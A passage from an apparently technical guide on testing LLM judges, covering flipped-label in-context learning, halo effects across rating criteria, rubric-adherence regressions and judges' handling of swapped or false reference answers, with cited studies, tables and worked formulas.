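Researchers used reversal to study language models before they applied it to judges. The early work concerned *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive film reviews, for instance, were labelled "negative". It then scored the model's answers on new items against the true labels. A model that had learned the swap should score below 50%.

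OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% across the tasks with correct labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. If it had reversed all its answers, it would have scored 9.7%. Smaller models mostly stayed at or above chance with flipped labels. The researchers concluded that only large models can override what a label normally means.

They also replaced the labels with nonsense words such as "foo" and "bar" to test whether a model could learn a new labelling rule when the labels had no familiar meaning. Training Google's PaLM models to follow instructions made them better at learning nonsense labels but worse at following flipped ones. Since these models could learn a new rule, their trouble with flipped labels was probably due to the labels' usual meaning and not to a general lack of ability. The HealthBench experiments provided no comparable evidence that their judge could learn a new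 rule.

*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that the effect of instruction training can be reversed. Further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored models' ability to follow flipped labels, even though that training included no flipped labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the original experiment on other model families and again found that flipped labels had more influence on larger models.

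More examples do not always solve the problem. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone failed badly on a flipped reasoning task, while training on the task did much better.

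Small models can apparently follow flipped labels in some cases, though studies disagree. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with little more than a billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that small models can't follow flipped labels. With eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on film reviews fell from about 90% to 47%, so it followed the new labels roughly half the time. But the prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative in the ordinary way, which contradicted the examples. A judge's prompt that defines 1 as excellent doesn't contain this contradiction.

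Krishna Kumar also reports that the models overrode the labels' meaning in exactly 0% of cases. By definition, the figure would be 0% for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both.

Small models can follow the labels in a prompt too closely. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that were all labeled "cat", then asked them to label descriptions of dogs. They answered correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples included both labels. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words instead, the models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. They seemed to treat the labels in the examples as the only answers available. These six models had no instruction training, but the effect also appeared in models that had been instruction-trained.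 In one of those, the usual chat format reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A judge's prompt often includes a few rated examples, and if they all have the same score, a small judge model may repeat that score regardless of the item or the criterion.

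## Rating the same item on several criteria

A tester can also look for a halo without changing the criteria, by having the judge rate the same items on several of them. The tester picks criteria that should vary independently, such as grammar and factual accuracy, and correlates the two sets of ratings. A halo will make the ratings correlate strongly.

The test again needs some items that should score differently on the two criteria. Here are four invented essays, rated by two invented judges.

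| | Careful judge, grammar | Careful judge, accuracy | Halo judge, grammar | Halo judge, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written, correct | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Badly written, wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Well written, wrong | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Badly written, correct | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

The careful judge's ratings for grammar and accuracy correlate at 0, and the halo judge's at 0.96. The two judges' ratings are identical on the first two essays, so those essays can't be used to tell the judges apart. Real collections tend to contain more essays like these, because students who write well often know their facts too. The tester therefore needs to know how strongly the criteria should correlate, and can find out by using human ratings or by altering the items.

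### Comparing with human raters

Text simplification means rewriting a difficult text in plain language. Two of the criteria for judging it, simplicity and meaning preservation, often conflict. A copy of the original, for example, preserves all of the meaning but simplifies nothing. In *DETECT*, Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025) had three German-speaking experts rate 360 machine-written simplifications. The experts' average ratings for simplicity and meaning preservation correlated at only 0.25, while the average ratings of three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, correlated at 0.82. For simplicity and fluency, the models' ratings correlated at 0.94.

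The models' ratings agreed well with the experts' on meaning preservation (0.77) but poorly on simplicity (0.28). We would expect this if the models' simplicity ratings were mostly based on something other than simplicity.

Noise can produce a similar gap between models and people, because random errors in two sets of ratings weaken the correlation between them. If the errors are independent, then

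$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets, the shares of their variance that are not noise. Suppose two criteria truly correlate at 0.8. Human ratings with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at 0.4, while a perfectly consistent judge's would correlate at 0.8 without any halo.

In the German study, noise explains little of the gap. The agreement among the experts (0.37 for simplicity and 0.78 for meaning preservation) implies reliabilities of about 0.64 and 0.91 for their average ratings. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between the experts' two ratings from 0.25 to about 0.33, still far below the models' 0.82. The same correction raises the models' correlation to 1.10, above the maximum possible value of 1. One explanation is that a model that overrates a text's simplicity also overrates its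 meaning preservation, as a halo would cause. But the agreement measure also counts differences in leniency as error, so these corrections are probably too large.

Human ratings are also an imperfect standard because they show a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites research on halo in human raters going back to 1920. If a judge's ratings on different criteria correlate as strongly as people's do, the judge may have as much halo as people.

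### Damaging one quality at a time

The tester can do without human ratings by damaging one quality of a good text. A judge that separates the criteria should then lower its score for that quality and leave unrelated scores unchanged.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* after noticing that GPT-3.5's ratings of news summaries on different criteria were more strongly correlated than experts' ratings were. For some criteria, its ratings even matched people's ratings of a different criterion better than their ratings of the one in the prompt.

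The researchers arranged 11 criteria in a tree because some contain others. Spelling mistakes, for example, should lower the score for grammar and for broader criteria such as fluency, but not for coherence. GPT-4 made 18 kinds of change to each of 1,000 texts, and 40 annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each change should affect. When the annotators had detailed definitions of the criteria, their answers matched the expected pattern 94.4% of the time.

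The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell after five of the changes.

| Change | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | No contradictions | Nothing invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Sentences reordered | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
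| Invented extra sentence | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 1.01 |

GPT-3.5 clearly showed a halo effect when summaries contained conflicting facts. In one example, a summary of a chat about tablets recommended Apple when the chat had favoured other brands. Such a summary can still be grammatical, yet conflicting facts lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points, about three quarters as much as they lowered the score for contradictions. Some drop in the "nothing invented" score is reasonable, since a false claim is arguably also an invention.

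Uncommon phrases and invented sentences mainly affected the criteria they were meant to affect, so the halo depended on the kind of damage. A single correlation between criteria would have hidden these differences. Reordering the sentences barely changed any score, including coherence. A damage test is informative only if the score for the damaged quality falls, so this test can't show whether the judge separates coherence from the other criteria.

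Vague definitions did not cause the halo. Five descriptions of each criterion, from a bare name to a full list of score levels, produced almost the same behaviour, although ratings for different criteria were more alike when the descriptions were less detailed. Even with no criterion in the prompt, GPT-3.5 penalised bad grammar and contradictions heavily. Hu and colleagues infer that the model applies these penalties by default and carries them over to whatever criterion the prompt names.

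GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the right score but worse at keeping the others unchanged. Telling the judge to use only the stated criterion helped slightly and unreliably, as did having it list specific errors first or check its rating afterwards. These models are several generations old, but the test is easy to repeat on a current judge.

### Allowing for how good the essay is

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, three times each. ENEM gives up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The average correlation between competency scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the models, compared with 0.64 for the human scores. These correlations mostly reflect real differences between students, so Sunkavalli does not count them as evidence of halo.

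To remove these differences, Sunkavalli used a statistical model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model. Leaving out a small term for the run, it is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_i - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of essay $i$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of judge $j$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of competency $d$ and $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching score $k$. The model predicts every score, and the difference between the actual and predicted score is the *residual*. If the prediction is 120 for all five competencies and the judge gives 160 for each, all five residuals are positive. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between a judge's residuals for different competencies.

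This removes the quality that all the raters recognise in an essay, but not a judge's own opinion of it. A judge that carefully assessed all five competencies and scored each one higher than the other raters did would also have five positive residuals, so the measure can't fully separate halo from genuine disagreement with the other raters.

Sunkavalli found that the judges showed less halo than trained human raters when both scored the same American essays on the same traits. On one set of essays, the median halo was 0.19 for 11 judges, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On a second set, the median was 0.37 for the judges, against 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. Sunkavalli ran this test after a planned comparison, having fixed the hypotheses and rules before collecting the data. The planned comparison had suggested that the judges had more halo, with an average of 0.26 against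 0.15 for the trained raters, but the two groups had rated different essays on different criteria.

The second comparison also has a weakness. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only people. With 11 judges and two people in the model, the estimate of an essay's quality is probably close to the judges' opinion. When the people disagree with that opinion, their residuals for the essay all shift in the same direction, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges have more halo than trained raters.

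The result for severity was much clearer. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the ENEM essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it. Yet all 12 judges' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation. On the American essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe judges was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%.

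With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, a severe judge. Adjusting Nova Lite's scores using 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. Severity can also change between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did.

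Pooling ratings from several judges can also create a false halo if some judges are more severe than others. Suppose two judges each give grammar and accuracy scores that are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, but one judge scores everything two points lower. In the pooled ratings, the correlation between the criteria is 0.5, because a low grammar score is more likely to come from the severe judge, who also tends to give low accuracy scores. The tester should therefore calculate the correlations separately for each judge and model version.

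### Predicting the verdict from the criterion scores

Some judges rate several criteria and then give an overall verdict. If the verdict is based on the criteria, the criterion scores should predict it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this *schematic adherence*. They tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then chose an overall winner in the same reply. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria.

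Let $o_i$ be the overall verdict on comparison $i$, as a score from 1 to 5, and let $f_{i1}$ to $f_{i5}$ be the criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues fitted

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variance in the verdicts that the fitted equation explains. A second version added the squares and products of the criterion scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two $R^2$ values.

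| Judge | $R^2$, simple equation | $R^2$, with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

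Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their own rubric. A low $R^2$ shows that this equation can't reproduce a judge's verdicts from its scores, but there are at least two possible explanations other than a hidden criterion.

Noise can lower $R^2$ even when no other criterion is involved, because the judge's verdict may vary at random after it has scored the criteria. Formatting failures add more noise, because the researchers recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract a score. This happened for an average of 13.5% of DeepSeek's criterion scores in one setting and 16.7% in another. Running each comparison twice would show how repeatable the verdicts are.

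The other is the prompt's instruction to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular task. Suppose a judge bases its verdict only on correctness for maths questions and only on style for poems. If there are equally many of each and the two scores are independent with equal variance, the best single equation gives each criterion a weight of one half, and $R^2$ is 0.5. The judge followed the prompt exactly, but half the variance in its verdicts counts as unexplained.

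A high $R^2$ can also be misleading. If a judge copies one impression into all five criterion scores and the verdict, $R^2$ is 1. The halo judge from the start of this section would also have an $R^2$ of 1 if its verdict were the average of its two ratings. Schematic adherence measures whether the verdict agrees with the criterion scores, so the tester has to check separately whether those scores measure different things.

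Feuer and colleagues found that most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. But high correlations were likely in their test because the answers came from models ranging from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a very weak model's answers are likely to be worse on most criteria. The researchers also told the judge in the rubric that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Without human ratings of the same answers, we can't tell how much of the correlation comes from a halo effect and how much from real differences in quality.

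The researchers also repeated the regression on Elo scores, which combine many wins and losses into one rating per model, and $R^2$ rose to 0.998. They take this to mean that Elo scores hide the judges' inconsistency. But averaging over hundreds of comparisons also removes random noise, and with only about a dozen models, an equation with 20 terms (single scores, squares and products) can fit the data perfectly whatever the values are.

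### Judges that agree with each other

Several judges can also share a halo. *Knowledge without Wisdom* had 16 models read transcripts of American primary-school maths lessons and rate seven dimensions of teaching, such as how the teacher managed behaviour and dealt with students' mistakes. A model's ratings on different dimensions were more strongly correlated than the experts' ratings were. The models also agreed more with one another than with the experts, as if they shared one general idea of good teaching. But the experts had watched videos of the lessons, so some of their disagreement with the models may come from things a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice.

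The researchers also report that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the misalignment error. This error is the squared difference between a model's rating and a measure of how much the teacher's students learned, with both put on a common scale. Because the error compares the model's rating with student learning rather than with an expert's rating, a model could apply the rubric perfectly and still have a large error if the rubric is a poor guide to how much students learn.

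Despite the 15% figure, changing the model or prompt could make a large difference to the error on individual lessons without reducing it overall. The interaction between model, dimension and lesson accounted for 19% of the variation in error, and the interaction between model, prompt and lesson accounted for 14%. The estimate for prompts alone was 2%, but it was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%.

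Rao and Callison-Burch found similar agreement among more recent judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On all seven of their datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For essays by English learners, agreement averaged 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between the judges and the labels, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Shared training and a shared halo are both possible reasons, but the researchers point out that noise in the human labels or a shared tendency to score low could also explain the pattern.

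Agreement on overall quality can also hide differences on particular criteria. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the Rasch model separately to ratings of the SummEval news summaries by people and by 17 open models. The larger models' estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.69 with the expert raters', but the sizes of the two groups' residuals, which show where ratings depart from a summary's general quality, correlated at only 0.09. Across all the models and human raters, the models had large residuals more often than people on factual consistency (75% of summaries against 51%) and less often on coherence (35% against 57%). The models may have rated coherence largely by general impression but checked consistency separately, although disagreement among the models could also produce large residuals.

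### One call or several

When a judge scores five criteria in one reply, it has already written the first score when it produces the second, so each score can influence the next. An obvious remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes this as a common set-up for open-ended tasks.

Rating each criterion in a separate call can't remove a general impression that comes from the item itself. Hu and colleagues asked for one criterion at a time, and conflicting facts still lowered GPT-3.5's grammar scores. Feuer and colleagues also scored some criteria in isolation, and the scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

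Sunkavalli found a larger benefit from using a separate call for each competency. The median residual halo of six low-cost judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same 125 essays, and five of the six judges improved. Part of that fall may come from noise. Random variation within one reply can push all five scores up or down together, whereas separate calls vary independently. This weakens the correlations even if the judge's general impression influences the scores just as much.

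A tester can run the joint prompt twice and correlate the grammar score from the first run with the accuracy score from the second, which excludes any noise the scores would share within a single reply. If the correlation is still lower when each criterion gets its own call, the judge separates the criteria better with separate calls.

Less halo does not necessarily mean better agreement with people. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 judges compare pairs of answers on five criteria in seven languages. They measured agreement with human preferences using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the three possible verdicts equally (first answer, second answer or tie). Judging each criterion in a separate call lowered the score by an average of 0.2 points when the judges gave only verdicts, and by 3.0 points when they also had to explain each verdict. The explanations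 were about twice as long in separate calls.

These averages are a weak test of halo because the human annotator preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another in only 10.2% of the comparisons. However, the annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties, and a judge with a strong halo would often pick the generally better answer there instead of calling a tie. If halo was the main cause of the judges' errors, separate calls should have helped with those cases. Each comparison also had only one original annotator, so some of the remaining disagreement may be due to the human labels.

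The effect also varies between judges. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that read images as well as text, found that scoring all the criteria together affected models unevenly, even with an instruction to treat each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch had their judges score the criteria both together and separately, and reached the same main conclusions. Separate calls are worth trying when the individual scores matter, such as when a student will see a mark for each skill. The tester can check whether they help a particular judge by repeating the damage test both ways and comparing how far each change lowers the scores it should not affect.

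## Giving the judge a reference answer it believes is wrong

Many grading prompts include a reference answer. A judge may compare each answer with the reference or mark from its own knowledge, and ordinary grading can't show which. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and both the reference and the student's answer are "Canberra". A judge that knows the capital would approve the answer whether or not it used the reference. To find out which it does, the tester needs a reference that conflicts with what the judge knows, such as "Sydney".

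### Two references and two answers

The full design crosses the original and the swapped reference with an answer that matches each. If the prompt tells the judge to mark by the reference, these are the correct verdicts:

| | Answer: Canberra | Answer: Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Canberra | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference: Sydney | Incorrect | Correct |

As with a reversed rubric, the correct verdict on each answer changes while the answer stays the same. A judge that uses only its own knowledge gets both verdicts right in the top row and both wrong in the bottom row. A judge that rejects everything when the reference looks wrong gets half the bottom row right.

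*Judging Against the Reference* applied this design to 13 judges: three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. It used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (facts about people, places and works) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA (facts that may change over time).

The researchers swapped the references in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same set, so a question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup got "Joyce John II", who is not a footballer. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, here the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. They kept only plausible swaps that none of the 13 judges believed. GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, and people checked the results.

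The paper's main measure is the accuracy gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}_{\text{original}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{swapped}}$$

Each accuracy is the percentage of correct verdicts across both answers to every question. The gap is 0 for a judge that always follows the reference and 100 for one that knows every answer and ignores the reference. It is 50 for a judge that marks every answer correctly with the original references but rejects every answer with the swapped ones.

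Here are the SciQ results for five of the judges under random swaps. The last two columns give the accuracy on each answer with the swapped reference.

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Gap | Rejects original answer | Approves swapped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 24.0% | 92.7% |
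| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 91.8% | 98.8% |

(The paper's summary and detailed figures differ slightly for the larger reasoning model, so its last two columns do not average to exactly 85.2%.)

The researchers' conclusion that judges disregard the reference in favour of their own knowledge is only half right for GPT-4o. It rejected the original answer 85.5% of the time, though that answer is true and a judge that disregarded the reference would have approved it. GPT-4o seems to have required an answer to both match the reference and be true, which is impossible when the reference is false. The small reasoning model instead approved the swapped answer 92.7% of the time and the original answer 76% of the time, as if matching either the reference or its own knowledge were enough. The two judges' gaps are fairly similar, so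 a tester who reported only the gap would miss this difference.

### Whether size and reasoning help

The paper also concludes that the problem persists as models become more capable, and this holds for larger models that answer without reasoning first. On NQ-Open with random swaps, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen-3 with 4 billion parameters and 28.9 with 30 billion. In the older Qwen-2.5 family, it was 23.7 points with 7 billion parameters, 30.4 with 32 billion and 24.2 with 72 billion.

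The last two rows of the SciQ table contradict the broader claim. Of the two 30-billion Qwen-3 models, the one trained to reason before answering had a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the other. The 4-billion reasoning model had a gap of 40.0, so size also helped among the reasoning models. GPT-5's largest gap on any of the four sets was 2.8 points, while GPT-4.1, released months earlier, had a gap of 41.1 on SciQ. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it shows that a capable judge can follow false references almost all the time.

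Asking an older model to reason is not a substitute for training it to. The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt, with these gaps on SciQ:

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Told to reason first, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 |

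Reasoning helped when the swapped reference was plausible but hurt when it was random. The researchers read 50 cases where reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one, and the written reasoning used outside knowledge in all of them. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference was "Bing Russell". GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the answer that matched the reference as incorrect. The instruction to use only the reference was the one prompt change that reduced the gap for random swaps on all four sets, by 30% to 40%. The researchers tested these prompts only on GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to newer judges.

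A model can be less likely to follow a prompt that contradicts what it knows when the question uses a picture instead of a name. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave seven vision-language models a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked about it by name or by picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B kept its own answer 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% of the time if it showed a picture. The 27-billion-parameter version kept its answer less than 4% of the time in both cases. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is larger, kept its answer 35% of the time with names and 56% with pictures, so size did not reliably solve the problem. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had little effect. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, but anyone testing a judge that marks answers about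 images should run the swapped-reference test with images too.

### How firmly the judge believes its own answer

A judge might fail with swapped references simply because they make the task unusual. *Judging Against the Reference* tests this using questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, with the judge's answer as the new reference. For the separation of church and state, for example, the original reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". On NQ-Open, the gap nearly vanished. The judges could therefore follow a changed reference when they agreed with it, which suggests that the earlier failures came from conflict with their own knowledge.

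On these questions, however, the original reference conflicts with the judge's belief. If every such conflict caused errors, the judges would have done worse with the original references, and the gap would have been negative instead of close to zero. A likely explanation is that judges are often unsure about the questions they get wrong and can recognize that the original reference is reasonable. If so, a conflict causes errors mainly when the judge is confident that the reference is false.

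Two other results fit this explanation. When a reference named a person, the researchers replaced that name with one from either the 50 most famous or the 50 least famous people in PopQA, measured by Wikipedia page views. The gap was larger with famous people for every judge. A judge has more information for ruling out Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man than for ruling out an obscure actor. The gap was also small for questions about fast-changing facts, where a judge's information may be out of date.

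Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, offer a way to measure how easily a model's answer moves. Take one question about one entity, such as the capital of Slovenia, and put different statements, or contexts, in front of it. The *susceptibility score* is

$$\chi = \sum_c p(c) \sum_a p(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c)}{p(a)}$$

where $p(c)$ is how often context $c$ occurs, $p(a \mid c)$ is the probability of answer $a$ after that context, and $p(a)$ is the probability of that answer averaged over all the contexts. The inner sum is the *persuasion score* of a single context, which measures how far that context moves the answers from their average. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score. It is 0 if the contexts make no difference.

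Suppose a question about a country has two possible answers, and a model sees one of two equally common contexts, each stating a different answer. If the country is unfamiliar, the model gives the stated answer a probability of 0.9 each time, so its susceptibility is 0.37, where the maximum for two answers is 0.69. If the country is familiar, the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.98 when the context states it and 0.90 when it doesn't, so its susceptibility is only about 0.015.

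Du and colleagues calculated these scores for six small Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact, using both real and made-up entities. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility scores were significantly lower for real entities than for made-up ones on 73 of the 122 with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, probably because larger models know more about real entities.

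A tester could apply the same formula to a judge by treating references as contexts and verdicts as answers. But the score, like the size of an interaction, ignores direction. A judge that approves an answer only when the reference contradicts it will score as high as one that always follows the reference. Du and colleagues also found that contexts that persuaded the model to give the stated answer had significantly higher persuasion scores for 59% of the open questions but only 34% of the yes-or-no questions, which are closer to a judge's verdicts. The score also depends on which contexts the tester includes, and Du and colleagues approximated each answer by its first token. The score is best used as a supplement to the four-cell accuracies, to show which items a judge holds firm views about.

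### What the task asks for

Whether a model should keep its own answer when the prompt contradicts it depends on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested whether models can keep their own answer or follow the prompt when told to. Five models answered 100 questions, each with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. One instruction told the model to use only the document. The other warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false document.

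| Model | Use only the document | Use your own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% |

The first column is less impressive than it looks, because many of the documents probably didn't contradict a firm belief. On a larger set of similar questions, the models answered only 40% to 62% correctly without a document. The second column shows a real difference between models, and fame mattered there too. Claude followed the document on 12% of the most obscure questions and none of the best-known ones.

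In the same study, when GPT-5.5 had no instruction about which source to trust, it followed the false document 98% of the time. That fell to 84% when it had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. A tester who wants to record a judge's beliefs before the test should therefore ask for its answer in a separate conversation.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found larger failures with longer passages. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible passage that contradicted it and 33.7% with a plausible one that did. When it had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its knowledge. This effect is much larger than the one for GPT-5 when marking answers, so the near-perfect SciQ result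 may not carry over to other tasks. But *Task Matters* used questions with more than one defensible answer and counted the model's original view as its knowledge, so changing its answer after reading a credible passage would often have been reasonable.

Sun and colleagues also tried to make models rely more on the passage. Adding an explanation of why the passage was right improved performance when the task was to follow the passage, but hurt it when the task was to ignore the passage. Repeating the passage also helped models follow it, and did less harm than the explanation when they had to ignore it. A judge that must follow its reference might therefore benefit from seeing it twice, although the study did not test this on judges.

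In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 1,151 AI-written answers to school and textbook physics questions. In one condition they corrupted the reference solution, for example by flipping a sign or making a number ten times too large. They compared the average of the five models' marks with marks from people, so following a false solution counted as an error. The typical error was 12.7% of the available marks with no solution, 8.3% with the right solution and 31.6% with the false one.

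So the models could mark fairly well from their own knowledge, but when given a false solution, they marked many correct answers as wrong. Their marks still ranked the answers much as people did, with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.85 when they were given no solution. A tester who checked only the ranking could therefore have missed the problem.

Yeadon and colleagues see this deference as a danger, but the same verdicts would count as correct in the swapped-reference test. They instructed the models to compare each answer strictly with the solution, and the models largely did. Judges also follow plausible swapped references more readily than random ones, and the corrupted solutions are more like the plausible ones, since a flipped sign looks like an ordinary mistake.

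### When a judge should override the reference

Real references contain errors and omissions, and a user may well want the judge to notice them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that had been marked wrong against a dataset's references but that human annotators judged factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, marking against the references wrongly approved 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. So an answer that matches the reference is usually safe to approve, but one that doesn't may deserve a second check.

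However, a judge's own knowledge may be less accurate than the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a method in which the judge answers the question itself and uses that answer as a guide. When the judge was confident in its own wrong answer, it penalised correct answers.

Whether a judge should override a reference it believes is wrong depends on how often each of them is wrong. Suppose 2% of references are wrong and the judge is wrong on 10% of questions, independently. Then only the reference is wrong in 1.8% of cases, and only the judge is wrong in 9.8%. When they disagree and one of them is right, the reference is right about 84% of the time, so overriding it will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. If instead 5% of references are wrong and the judge is wrong on only 1% of questions, the judge is right in about 84% of these disagreements. The same judge could therefore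 be right to override an old trivia set but not an expert's answer key.

Conflicts between the reference and the judge's own belief may be rare in ordinary grading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 Gemini 2.5 Flash verdicts that found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and approved an answer to "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" that would have satisfied a user who meant the question differently.

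A judge can mark by the reference and also report that the reference looks wrong, but current models often don't do this unprompted. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, documents that contradicted facts the models had shown they knew. On most of the question sets, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of all responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and two open models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer the user would see.

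In a second experiment, the models used such documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which people are also most likely to miss. A flag is therefore useful, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the reference is right.

### Wording the instruction fairly

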